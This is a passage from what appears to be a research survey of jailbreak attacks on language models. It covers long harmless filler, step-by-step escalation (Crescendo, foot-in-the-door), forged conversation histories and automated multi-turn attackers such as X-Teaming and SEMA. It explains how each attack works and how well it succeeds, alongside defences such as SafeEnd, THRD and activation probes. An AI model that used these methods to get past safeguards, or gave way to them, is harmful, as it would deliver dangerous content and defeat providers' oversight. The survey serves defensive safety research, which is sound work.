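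Two further experiments are evidence that length alone does not explain the attack's success. Shah and colleagues found that unrelated web-page code, used as filler against Llama, had much less effect than related passages of similar length. The attack also became much less successful when they moved the request from the start of a 20,000-token prompt to the end. Position had the same effect on a browser agent built on GPT-4o under several kinds of attack.

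Adding filler can also be a better use of a limited number of tokens than repeating a bare request. If the target model may process 10,000 tokens in total and a bare request takes 100, the attacker can try 100 times without filler or about nine times with 1,000 tokens of it. Shah and colleagues calculated that about 1,000 tokens of filler was the best choice under that limit, and that with a limit of 50,000 tokens it was better to make about five attempts with 10,000 tokens each. They did not count the work of writing the filler, which an attacker can reuse or have a small model produce.

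### Fewer refusals or less ability

A long prompt can make a model refuse less often and also make it worse at the task. If r is the share of harmful requests it refuses, and a is the share of the remaining ones it manages to carry out, then

harmful success rate = (1 − r) · a

Suppose that a model's refusal rate falls from 80% to 40%, while the share of its non-refused responses that are harmful falls from 90% to 20%. Its overall rate of harmful responses then drops from 18% to 12%, even though it refuses less often. Mistral showed a similar pattern under Ninja, where its refusals became rarer but the attack's success rate fell slightly. Qwen likewise refused least often when the request was in the middle of the filler, but it also produced the fewest harmful answers there, probably because it tended to overlook the request.

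*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured agents' refusals and ability on AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks with harmless counterparts and simulated tools. The study added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In the main experiment, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

Padding could raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on the model. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of it, while its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half the starting rate according to its main text. By then the model's score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero and its score on harmful tasks had also collapsed, so it refused fewer harmful tasks without completing more of them. GPT-5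 still refused most harmful tasks with up to 150,000 tokens of padding. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until the padding approached the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, where refusals jumped.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the increase in refusals, so more refusals do not necessarily mean a safer model. GPT-4.1-nano refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, and its ability had declined further.

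Late refusals matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent may have already gathered information or taken an action. In a small share of the refused tasks, the agent called tools before it declined. This share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok.

### Results on newer models

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results for 15 models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They placed harmful requests word for word inside texts of up to 64,000 tokens and ended each prompt by asking the model to synthesise the material. This test was a baseline for a different attack that splits the request into fragments. Without filler, every model responded safely to all 100 requests. The average rate of safe responses was still 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000.

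GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% throughout, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% and then 55%. Fu and colleagues count an answer as safe unless it completely fulfils the request, so answers counted as safe may include partial compliance and cases where the model missed the request. Even so, neutral padding looks like a weak attack on most of these models.

Added text can be far more effective when its subject is well chosen. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) describes an attack that uses safety-research papers as context and reports success rates of 93% to 100% on GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models. On the same models, X-Teaming, one of the two conversational attacks in the SafeEnd tests, reached between 18% and 59%. The papers make a harmful request look like legitimate research instead of burying it in text.

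*BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests even newer models in long agent runs where the pressure to comply continues after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 each ended in unsafe completion in no more than 10% of the runs where they had first refused, compared with 47% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A refusal can therefore hold through a long run, though the benchmark tests the effect of continued pressure, not of harmless padding.

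### Diluted attention

One possible explanation is that the model refuses less often because, in a long prompt, the request has too little influence at the point where the reply begins. When a model processes a token, each attention head distributes a fixed total of weight over the text up to that point, so added text leaves less weight for the rest. If the weight were spread evenly, a 50-token request would receive 5% of it in a 1,000-token prompt and 0.25% in a 20,000-token prompt.

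The best evidence comes from *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), a study of safety classifiers such as LlamaGuard-3. The researchers hid harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from 256 to about 32,000 words, the share of harmful passages that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25% on average. As a control, the researchers filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage, so that nothing diluted it, and detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution accounts for most of the loss, but some seems to come from length itself.

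They also measured attention in six of the classifiers. As the neutral text grew, the attention weight on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting value. An even spread of attention would have reduced it far more, since the text grew 128-fold, so the classifiers were still picking out the passage to some extent.

To test whether attention affects the decision, Chen, Wu and Hu multiplied the weight on the harmful passage by eight in the few components that tracked it best. Detection rose by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change to randomly chosen components gave no useful improvement. Hiding all the neutral text raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Attention in those components is therefore one cause of missed detections, though apparently not the largest.

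There is less evidence on models that answer questions, which do a different job from classifiers. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that a harmful request receives relatively less attention as a model's harmless reasoning grows longer. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) examines prompts that ask a model several questions at once. Adding harmless questions weakened an internal signal associated with refusal at the end of the prompt, even though the model still registered the harmful question where it appeared.

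Studies disagree about whether filler related to the request weakens refusals more than unrelated filler. Shah and colleagues think related passages work better because the model pays attention to them and ignores unrelated code. But in the batch experiments, unrelated mathematics problems weakened the refusal signal more than related questions did. The effect may depend on whether the model has to work on the added text. It must solve the mathematics problems to answer the prompt, whereas it can skip web-page code.

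### Position and training

The same request in the same filler succeeds less often at the end of the prompt than at the start. Dilution alone can't explain this, so position must matter too. Models often give more weight to recent text, and a request at the end is right next to the reply. Shah and colleagues offer this explanation, but their account is inconsistent, because elsewhere in the paper they suggest that models favour instructions at the start. Hadeliya and colleagues found that agents kept more of their ability when the padding came before the task, which also fits an advantage for recent text.

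Safety instructions also become less effective the further they are from the jailbreak. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, placed a safety instruction at the start of the prompt and a jailbreak at the end, with varying amounts of text from old books in between. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the instruction worked well when the gap was short and steadily less well as it grew. With enough padding, the model resisted the jailbreak less often than it did with the same padding and no instruction, which nobody has explained. Changes to the model's weights or activations that acted at every token kept working at all the lengths tested.

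The remaining possible explanation is that safety training uses short prompts. Shah and colleagues suggest that this training mostly shows models a harmful request followed immediately by a refusal, so a request followed by thousands of tokens of encyclopedia text is unfamiliar. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones before instruction training, and that the reverse was true afterwards. Training may have protected the model only against the kind of long prompt it covered. None of these studies tested the idea directly by training a model to refuse requests buried in long harmless text and then checking whether the weakness disappeared.

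### What a refusal example could do

The theory behind SafeEnd gives little reason to expect it to work here. Its refusal demonstration is meant to counteract the model's tendency to imitate harmful answers in the prompt, but an essay or an encyclopedia passage contains none. If the problem is instead that the request has too little influence on the reply, an example about bypassing security checks does not increase that influence.

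The defence might still help because it comes at the end of the prompt. Chen and colleagues found their refusal example far more effective at the end of a many-shot prompt than at the start, and the fading effect of the safety instruction in Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment also suggests that position matters. A refusal just before the reply could have the same advantage after 20,000 tokens of harmless text. A reminder to check the user's request for harm could have it too, and would also direct the model back to a request it might overlook. Repeating the request at the end would go further, because it would counteract the attacker's choice of where to put it. Shah and colleagues recommend something similar for products that handle long documents, where the software could always place the user's question last.

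Nobody seems to have tried SafeEnd against harmless filler. The longest average prompt length that Chen and colleagues list is 5,330 tokens, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is about a quarter of the length at which Shah and colleagues tested position. A trial would also need long prompts with innocent questions, because if the refusal works by being the last thing before the reply, it might also make the model refuse to summarize a long report that a user has pasted in.

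## Conversations that reach a harmful request by small steps

In an escalation attack, the attacker opens with a harmless question, builds each new question on the model's last answer and moves a little closer to his goal each time. Unlike an attacker who states the full request and surrounds it with harmless filler, he avoids stating it, so his final message can look innocent even though the answer to it is harmful.

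### How the steps work

Suppose a bookshop's assistant has instructions not to reveal how a novel ends, and it refuses when a user asks directly. The user then asks which themes the novel deals with and gets three. He asks how the second one develops, then how this affects the main character in the later chapters. Finally, he asks the assistant to combine its last two answers into a short summary. After the direct request, the user never mentions the ending and only points to material the assistant has supplied.

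The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tested it by hand and then automated it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. In the automated version, GPT-4 reads the target's latest reply and writes the next question, for up to ten rounds. If the target refuses, the program deletes the question and the refusal from the target's context window and tries another question. The attacking model keeps a record of the refusals.

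Crescendo's designers compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which a person who has agreed to a small favour becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. Weng and colleagues named an attack after this technique in 2025. Li and colleagues describe that attack as a conversation that starts with safe topics related to the goal and gradually becomes more sensitive, while a second model rephrases requests and writes bridging turns between the steps.

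Neither attack needs a long prompt. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) produced 149 successful Crescendo conversations against Llama-3.1-8B, averaging about three user messages each.

Li and colleagues classify 45 multi-turn methods by what the attacker organises: the content of the questions (dialogue escalation), the plan behind them (strategy refinement), a set of related conversations explored together (trajectory branching), or the division of a task between separate sessions (session splitting). A method can have several labels. Foot-in-the-door counts only as dialogue escalation, while Crescendo also counts as strategy refinement because it reacts to the target's replies. Forty of the 45 methods count as dialogue escalation, a category broad enough to include attacks that use analogies or break a question into parts.

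### Pointing instead of naming

Russinovich and colleagues studied a short Crescendo conversation with Llama 2 70B by removing or changing its messages. The goal was a mild one, to get the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked for a short history of English swearing, the second for the history of one word, and the third for a paragraph using "it". The model usually began a refusal with "I" and an agreement with "Sure", so the team used the probabilities of those two openings to estimate how likely it was to comply.

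With all three messages, the estimated chance of success was 99.9%. Without the first message, it dropped to 17.3%. When the team kept the first two messages but replaced "it" in the third with the word itself, the chance fell below 1%, even though the request was the same. In this example, the model's refusal depended heavily on whether the latest message named the forbidden thing. This is only one example, on an old model, and a reply that begins with "Sure" does not always go on to provide what was asked for.

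The team also restored the model's last answer one sentence at a time before sending the final message. The chance of success rose as more of the answer returned. No single sentence was essential, because the chance still reached 100% when they left out the most influential one. The rise faltered only where the answer included a reminder that the word was controversial, so a caution in the conversation could work against the attack.

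On 50 AdvBench requests, automated Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro, compared with 37.0% and 35.4% for many-shot jailbreaking. The comparison favours Crescendo, because each of its runs could last ten rounds while a many-shot attempt was a single prompt. The researchers also had to build the many-shot prompts from different examples than the original many-shot study used. GPT-4 both wrote the Crescendo questions and judged the answers.

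### Escalation compared with persistence

A fairer comparison gives every approach the same requests and a similar number of turns. Li and colleagues did this with 100 harmful requests from a collection called JailbreakBench. They sent each request directly, or rephrased it up to ten times after refusals, or approached it through a foot-in-the-door conversation of up to ten turns. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, with GPT-4o as the judge:

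| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 34 | 43 | 12 | 5 |
| Repeated rephrasing | 37 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| Escalation | 96 | 82 | 71 | 44 |

Rephrasing added at most six percentage points to the rate for a direct request, while escalation added 39 to 62, so the extra turns alone did not produce the effect.

However, the two kinds of conversation differ in more than their organisation, because repeated rephrasing fills the history with the model's own refusals while escalation fills it with helpful answers. If earlier refusals make later ones more likely, the accumulated refusals account for some of the gap. The experiment also did not give the persistent attacker a fresh conversation for each attempt, so it does not rule out that multi-turn attacks work only because they allow many tries.

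Another experiment by Li and colleagues kept the number of turns the same and changed the order of the questions. It used preparatory questions with labels for how malicious they were, followed by one of 50 AdvBench requests. The questions rose in severity, stayed mild throughout, or came in random order. These are the success rates on the final requests, in per cent:

| Preparatory questions | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Mistral | ChatGLM | Qwen2 | Llama-3 | Gemma-2-9B |
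| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising severity | 96 | 100 | 100 | 74 | 100 | 82 | 72 |
| Mild only | 96 | 100 | 90 | 66 | 96 | 46 | 48 |
| Random order | 24 | 28 | 100 | 60 | 94 | 48 | 66 |

Rising severity tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral, contrary to Li and colleagues' claim that it did best on every model. It beat both alternatives by a wide margin only on Llama-3. On Gemma it was far ahead of mild questions but only three requests ahead of random order.

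The Vicuna results are the most surprising. Mild questions were enough to prepare these models for the harmful request, but the attack failed when the same number of questions came in random order. A severe question near the start may have drawn a refusal that stayed in the conversation history, but Li and colleagues do not test this.

Small differences in the table mean little. In a follow-up experiment, the team raised the severity by one level at each of four steps, which seems to be the same schedule as in the table's first row, but the results differed. The attack succeeded on 68% of requests against Llama-3, compared with 82% in the table, and on 96% against ChatGLM, compared with 74%.

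The follow-up also tried uneven steps that ended at the same severity, and the best pattern varied by model. On Llama-3, pausing after the first step and making a double jump at the end raised the success rate from 68% to 96%, but on Qwen2 the same change lowered it from 100% to 28%. Even steps had the best average across the seven models, at 90%, so an attacker who knows nothing about the target could reasonably start with them.

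Attacks succeed even more often when the attacker can revise the plan. Li and colleagues built three versions of X-Teaming with the same limit of seven turns, ranging from one that followed a fixed plan to one in which a language model chose each move based on the whole history. The success rate rose from 54% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 27% to 47% on Gemini-3.1-Flash. The versions differed in several ways at once, so the gain can't be attributed to any one feature.

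Apart from Gemini-3.1-Flash, all the target models in these comparisons date from 2023 or 2024. The results are good evidence that how a conversation is organised can affect whether an attack succeeds, but they do not show how often escalation works against the strongest current models.

### Measurements inside the model

If escalation works because the model fails to detect that the conversation has become harmful, its activations might show this. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this in the ordinary Llama-3-8B and in a version trained with circuit breakers. This training pushes the activations for harmful text away from their usual directions, so that the model cannot continue with a harmful answer.

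Earlier work had found that circuit breakers reduced the success of various single-prompt attacks to an average of 3.8%. They were much less effective against Crescendo, which succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% against the one with circuit breakers, over ten harmful goals with 20 automated attempts each.

For the internal measurements, the team carried out five successful conversations by hand, because the automated judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. They first gave the model only the last question and this answer, then restored the earlier exchanges one at a time, starting with the most recent, until the whole conversation was back.

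At each stage they recorded the activations at every token of the final answer and passed them to a probe, a small classifier that labels activations as harmful or harmless. They had trained the probe on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless examples, each a single question with its answer. The probe correctly labeled more than 99% of the tokens from the same collection that were not used in training.

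The probe labelled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful when the team restored more of the conversation. In four of the five conversations, the share dropped sharply after the team restored one earlier exchange. With the full conversation restored, the answer looked more harmless than harmful. When the team replaced the conversation with a direct statement of the harmful goal, the same answer looked much more harmful.

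Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each Crescendo message lacks an explicit harmful context, so the model's internal representations stay in a harmless region and the model complies. By the last turn, the conversation contains everything needed for the harmful answer, but the model still represents that answer as harmless. This also explains why circuit breakers fail against Crescendo, since they react to the activations that single harmful requests produce.

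The evidence for this account is thin because it comes from only five conversations with two versions of one model, and the attack succeeded in all five. A comparison with failed attempts could show whether the activations stay on the harmful side when the model refuses. The probe was trained only on single exchanges, and the team acknowledges that it may therefore respond partly to the presence of a conversation instead of to harm. Testing the same harmful answer after an ordinary conversation would help separate these two effects.

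Even a perfect probe might correctly give a lower reading, because the same sentences can be more innocent in reply to a question about history than in reply to a request for instructions. This is still a safety problem, since the attacker can use the sentences in either case.

Another test examined the role of the model's own earlier answers. The team pasted the whole conversation into one user message, without the labels that mark the assistant's turns. The probe's readings were almost the same, and the attack generally still worked. Authorship therefore seems to have made very little difference in these conversations, although Russinovich and colleagues had suspected that models give special weight to text they wrote themselves.

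In the second test, the team hid the content of the earlier answers from the final one. This made the final answer look more harmful in some conversations and changed little in others. The model's earlier answers can therefore contribute to the effect, but the user's messages sometimes seem to be enough on their own.

### Whether many-shot jailbreaking works the same way

Chen and colleagues reported a similar drift for many-shot jailbreaking, in which a harmful question moved to the harmless side of a plot as they added harmful demonstrations before it. In both studies, adding preceding text made the model's internal representation of something harmful look less harmful. The two attacks may exploit the same weakness, but this similarity alone does not prove it.

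But the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of an openly harmful question, before the model began to answer, while Bullwinkel and colleagues recorded them throughout an existing harmful answer. In Crescendo, the last question often looks harmless by itself, so the model can accept it without any drift in the activations.

The two attacks also put almost opposite content before the final request. A many-shot prompt contains dozens of answers to unrelated harmful questions, from which the model can pick up the habit of answering them, while a Crescendo conversation contains a few mostly harmless answers about one subject. Those answers don't show the model how to treat harmful requests, but they do establish what "it" refers to in the final request. A general habit of agreeing is not a convincing explanation for Crescendo either,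 because in the study of mixed demonstrations, answered harmless questions made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to comply with a later harmful one.

On present evidence, the two attacks most likely begin differently but leave the model in a similar state, one that does not trigger a refusal. Many-shot jailbreaking makes compliance a more natural continuation of an openly harmful request, while escalation changes what the request appears to be. Neither study ran the experiment needed to test this. Researchers could train a single probe, run both attacks on the same model and compare activations just before the reply. They could then shift the activations back in each case to see whether the same change restores the refusal.

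### Forged transcripts

Instead of escalating through a real conversation, an attacker can invent one. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues did this with hundreds of exchanges, but Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, needed only a short history. In their Context Compliance Attack, the attacker submits a fabricated transcript in which the assistant discusses a sensitive subject and offers to say more. The attacker then accepts the offer, without any gradual escalation.

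The attack is possible because many model providers don't store the conversation between requests. The user's software sends the whole history each time, and the provider accepts it as genuine. Russinovich and Salem tried 11 sensitive tasks on 18 models, including GPT-4.5, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and checked the answers by hand. All the models except the two versions of Llama 2 carried out at least some of the tasks.

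Russinovich and Salem do not report how often the models complied without the forged history, so it is unclear how much the forgery raised the success rate. A model might agree to some of the tasks anyway, such as describing a fight that ends in violence. They also counted a task as a success if any of five attempts worked.

They propose that providers either store conversations themselves or sign the history cryptographically so that any change can be detected. These measures would stop a user from altering the official transcript, but not someone who runs an open model on their own computer. They would not stop Crescendo, because its transcript is genuine. An attacker could also paste an invented conversation into an ordinary message. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted real conversations into a message, the attack usually still worked, so verifying the history would probably block only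 one route of attack.

### Detectors that lose the trail

If no single message reveals the attacker's goal, it seems natural to give a detector more of the conversation. Sheta and colleagues tested this idea with GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and computes a gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients in a similar direction. The score is therefore

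score = cos(g, u)

where g is the gradient for the new text, u is the average gradient for known harmful requests, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way.

To apply this to a conversation, Sheta and colleagues scored a sliding window of one or more user messages and kept the highest score. They compared 537 human-written jailbreak conversations with ordinary conversations. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

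With windows of three messages, the result was 0.98 when the ordinary conversations came from a language model and 0.76 when they came from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. A warning threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the artificial conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak attempts, which would make the detector look somewhat worse than it is. Even so, a provider could not use a detector that flags most real conversations.

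More context made detection worse on Llama-3.1-8B. Scoring each message separately gave 0.81, while scoring all the user's messages together gave 0.74. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the harmful direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the full history did best, at 0.59 compared with 0.56 for single messages, though neither figure is far above chance.

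For the 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the detector scored 0.50 with single messages and 0.31 with windows of three. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations, though nobody had designed them to fool it. The Crescendo messages were calm and formal, while real users sometimes write about sensitive subjects in emotional or aggressive language.

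Sheta and colleagues gave the detector only the user's messages, because they wanted to catch an attack before the model answered. But in Crescendo, most of the dangerous material appears in the model's replies. LlamaGuard-3, which was built to read replies as well, did even worse under the same restriction, scoring 0.15 for windows of three messages. These tests show that joining the user's messages together is a poor way to use a conversation to detect attacks, but they don't show that attacks are undetectable from the whole conversation.

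### A defence that keeps a running score

THRD, a defence by Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), assesses the whole conversation with three checks. In the first, a language model rates the risk of the current message from 1 to 5. The second looks for a pattern of escalation in the history, and the third considers whether the model's previous answer could help someone to do harm. The protected model does not need retraining.

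If R is the rating of the current message and H is a penalty from the two other checks at the previous turn, the risk score is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · H

The conversation history raises the score most when the current message looks mild. For example, if the penalty were 2, a message rated 2 would score 3.5, a message rated 4 would score 4.5, and a message rated 5 would stay at 5. THRD adds a further penalty if the scores have not fallen over three turns. It answers normally when the score is low, answers under additional safety instructions when it is medium, and refuses when it is high. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in that conversation.

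On HarmBench, it reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 100% to 4.0% against Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% against Llama-3-8B. Two defences that examined each turn separately left the rate against Qwen at 63.5% and 86.2%. It also held Tempest, an attack that explores many conversational paths, to 2.1% on Qwen and 0.6% on Llama. Undefended success rates vary between experiments, however. In the SafeEnd experiments, X-Teaming succeeded on only 42.0% of HarmBench requests against the same Qwen model without a defence.

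The main tests did not include Crescendo or the foot-in-the-door attack, so they support THRD as a defence against adaptive conversations more than as a defence specifically against attacks that proceed by small steps. More than 70% of attacks drew their first refusal at the second turn or later, which Ma, Xu and colleagues take as evidence that a defence needs the conversation history. But a monitor that checked each message separately would also allow a harmless opening, so the comparison with the other two defences is better evidence.

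THRD examines an answer only after the user has received it, and uses the result at the next turn. If an attack goes from a mild question to a harmful answer in a single step, this check comes too late to block that answer.

The permanent refusal could also be a serious problem for ordinary users. THRD raised wrong refusals on XSTest by only 2.8 percentage points on each model, but XSTest consists of separate questions, not conversations. If THRD wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, independently of each other, it would shut down about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. Measuring the real figure would require long ordinary conversations, preferably from actual users, since the artificial ones gave a misleading picture of GradSafe.

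### A refusal that the attacker cannot delete

The theory behind SafeEnd is that a refusal demonstration counteracts harmful ones. This barely applies to escalation, since a Crescendo conversation contains no harmful demonstrations at the start. Yet Chen and colleagues report a 0.0% success rate for Crescendo against their defence.

Crescendo's design may explain this. Its program removes refused questions from the conversation, so the target always continues from a history of helpful answers. SafeEnd adds a refusal that the attacker cannot remove. The reminder that interrupted the rise in the swear-word experiment also suggests that a caution close to the final request can counteract the material before it. However, that reminder was about the subject of the conversation, whereas SafeEnd's example is about something else.

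If the defence instead works by keeping the model from connecting the last message to the answers it refers to, it could also make the model misunderstand ordinary requests such as "make that shorter" or "use the second one". Tests such as GSM8K and XSTest would miss this problem because their questions don't refer to earlier messages. A better test would insert the refusal pair into harmless conversations that depend on such references and count how often the model still understood what the user meant.

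## Attackers who change course after each refusal

When a model refuses, Crescendo deletes the question and tries another, but it keeps the same general approach. Other adaptive attackers also change the approach, returning with a different cover story. Human attackers did this before programs could, and some published defences performed poorly against them.

### What human attackers found

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a Scale AI experiment in which experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested four defences built on Llama-3-8B. They worked through a chat window on 240 HarmBench requests, which excluded the copyright ones, and could not see inside the model or edit its earlier answers. Each had 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages. If the first person succeeded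 only in part, a second started over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attempt counted as a success only if the attacker, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged it to be one.

Cygnet's designers had reported that no attack succeeded in their own tests of the defence, but the red-teamers succeeded against it on 70.4% of requests. For the other three defences, the team compared the red-teamers with six automated single-turn attacks, counting a request as broken if any of the six worked. The red-teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined rate. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Scale released 537 successful conversations, with about five prompts in each.

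The study replaced programs with people, one turn with many, and a fixed procedure with up to three fresh attempts, all at the same time, so it can't show how much the extra turns contributed. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations had more than one turn, but some of those turns may have been failed attempts that added nothing.

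The finding that has held up best is that automated attacks did not reliably show which of two defences was stronger. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than a related defence called RR, but the red-teamers broke Cygnet more often.

### Dividing the work among models

Human red-teaming is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate it. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four components, each run by a language model. A planner writes up to 50 plans for one harmful request. Each plan has a persona, a setting, a general approach and a path from a neutral opening to the goal. For the bookshop assistant that must not reveal a novel's ending, one plan might present the user as a teacher preparing a lesson and another as an actor about to record the audiobook.

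An attacking model then follows one plan, writing each message after reading the conversation so far. A verifier scores every reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance). If the score stays the same or rises, the conversation moves to the next step of the plan. If it falls, an optimiser rewrites the last message up to four times to try to raise the score. If the plan runs out before the limit of seven turns, the planner extends it using what has happened so far. The attack ends when any reply scores 5.

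On HarmBench, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of requests against GPT-4o, 98.1% against DeepSeek-V3 and 85.5% against Llama-3-8B. It also succeeded on 96.2% of requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reputation for resisting single-turn attacks, although Rahman and colleagues allowed ten turns per conversation for that model. Successful conversations took about four turns.

GPT-4o was both the verifier that guided the attack and the judge that counted the successes. This tends to inflate the result, because the program keeps searching until GPT-4o scores a reply as a 5, and some of those scores will be mistakes. A separate classifier from HarmBench agreed with GPT-4o on 84.5% of verdicts, and LlamaGuard-3 agreed on 69.1%.

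### An attacker that does its adapting in advance

An attacking program that adapts to the target's replies can stray from its goal. A conversation meant to extract instructions for breaking into a computer may turn into a discussion of the ethics of hacking, in which the target neither refuses nor gives a harmful answer. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this intent drift and addresses it with an attacking model that writes all its messages before the conversation starts, so they don't depend on the target's replies.

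The attacking model learns by reinforcement. It writes a complete series of messages, the training program plays them against a stand-in target, and an evaluation model scores the last reply:

reward = ½ · alignment · (risk + detail)

Alignment measures whether the reply still answers the original harmful request, risk measures how dangerous it is, and detail measures how specific it is. Each runs from 0 to 1. Because alignment multiplies the other two, a reply that drifts far off the subject scores close to zero. A reply with 0.9 for risk and detail but 0.1 for alignment scores 0.09, while a vaguer reply that stays on the subject, with 0.5 for risk and detail and 0.9 for alignment, scores 0.45.

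With one attempt per request, SEMA succeeded on an average of 80.1% of AdvBench requests across three target models. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was both the stand-in target during training and one of the models attacked afterwards, which probably raised the average. Still, an attacker evidently doesn't need to react during the conversation if it has already learned from many simulated ones. A provider who looks for users rephrasing their requests after a refusal wouldn't detect this kind of attack.

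### Many turns or many tries

These attacks may work simply because more turns give an attacker more tries, with the conversation itself contributing little. If each independent try has a 5% chance of success, an attacker succeeds at least once 23% of the time in five tries and 64% of the time in twenty, without any persuasion or gradual escalation.

Real requests differ in difficulty, which slows the growth. Suppose half the requests succeed on 10% of tries and the other half never succeed. The average is still 5% per try, but after twenty tries at each request, the attacker has succeeded on only 44% of them.

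X-Teaming's own results look much like what repeated independent attempts would produce. Against a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training, it succeeded on 70.7% of requests with 10 plans and on 97.6% with 40. If every plan had the same independent chance of success, the 10-plan result would imply a chance of about 12% per plan, and 40 plans would succeed on 99.3% of requests. The measured rate is slightly lower, as expected if some requests are harder than others.

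Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested the objection more directly by rebuilding five multi-turn attacks in one framework and limiting their budgets. Under the original settings, an attack could send the target up to 50 messages and start again after failing. Under the limited settings it could send ten messages, retry a turn three times at most, and never restart. The researchers also replaced each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which three judges all had to agree that it had succeeded. These are the success rates against GPT-5 on 159 HarmBench requests, in per cent:

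| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 18.3 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 25.2 |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Foot-in-the-door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 7.6 |

Chain of Attack plans a series of questions that move steadily closer to the goal, and ActorBreaker approaches the goal through people and things connected with it. Both lost around half their success or more when they could no longer start again, and X-Teaming lost nearly half. Foot-in-the-door did almost as well without the larger budget, but it lost almost all its success when two other judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded. Crescendo looked weakest at first but finished second, and it came first against GPT-4o and two Llama models.

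The same framework let the team swap parts between attacks. The part that writes the messages mattered most, and Crescendo's was the best of the five. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which write each message after reading the target's replies, did better than the attacks that plan ahead. SEMA's results suggest that a model with enough training can plan ahead without doing much worse, so the older attacks may have fallen behind because of how they planned.

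Zhang and colleagues also compared X-Teaming's list of distinct plans with repeated runs of Crescendo's single approach, which differed only because of randomness in the writing model. After enough runs, the two did about equally well. This suggests, as the sceptic would argue, that much of the benefit of many plans comes from making many attempts.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, comes closest to separating the effect of repeated attempts from that of conversation history. The attacking model sees all the earlier replies, but the defending model sees only the current message, so the attacker cannot build up a history. Across 21 scenarios, the first message succeeded 0 to 1% of the time. After 15 rounds, the total success rate was between 8.3% and 19.0%, depending on the models involved. Independent attempts that each succeeded 0.6% to 1.4% of the time would produce the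 same totals, and those rates are close to the first message's. The attackers may have learned from the replies, but repeated attempts alone could explain the totals.

The best evidence against the sceptic is the earlier comparison, in which escalation far outperformed repeated rephrasing over a similar number of turns. But all the rephrased requests in that comparison came in one conversation, after the model's refusals. The fairest test would give one attacker ten turns of escalation and the other ten separate conversations with one request in each, but nobody seems to have run it.

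Escalation probably has a real effect, and repeated tries probably account for much of the gap between a moderate success rate and one close to 100%. The two need different defences. A provider can slow down repeated tries by limiting how often an account may retry after a refusal, even if no conversation looks suspicious, but this would do little against a single well-built conversation of four turns.

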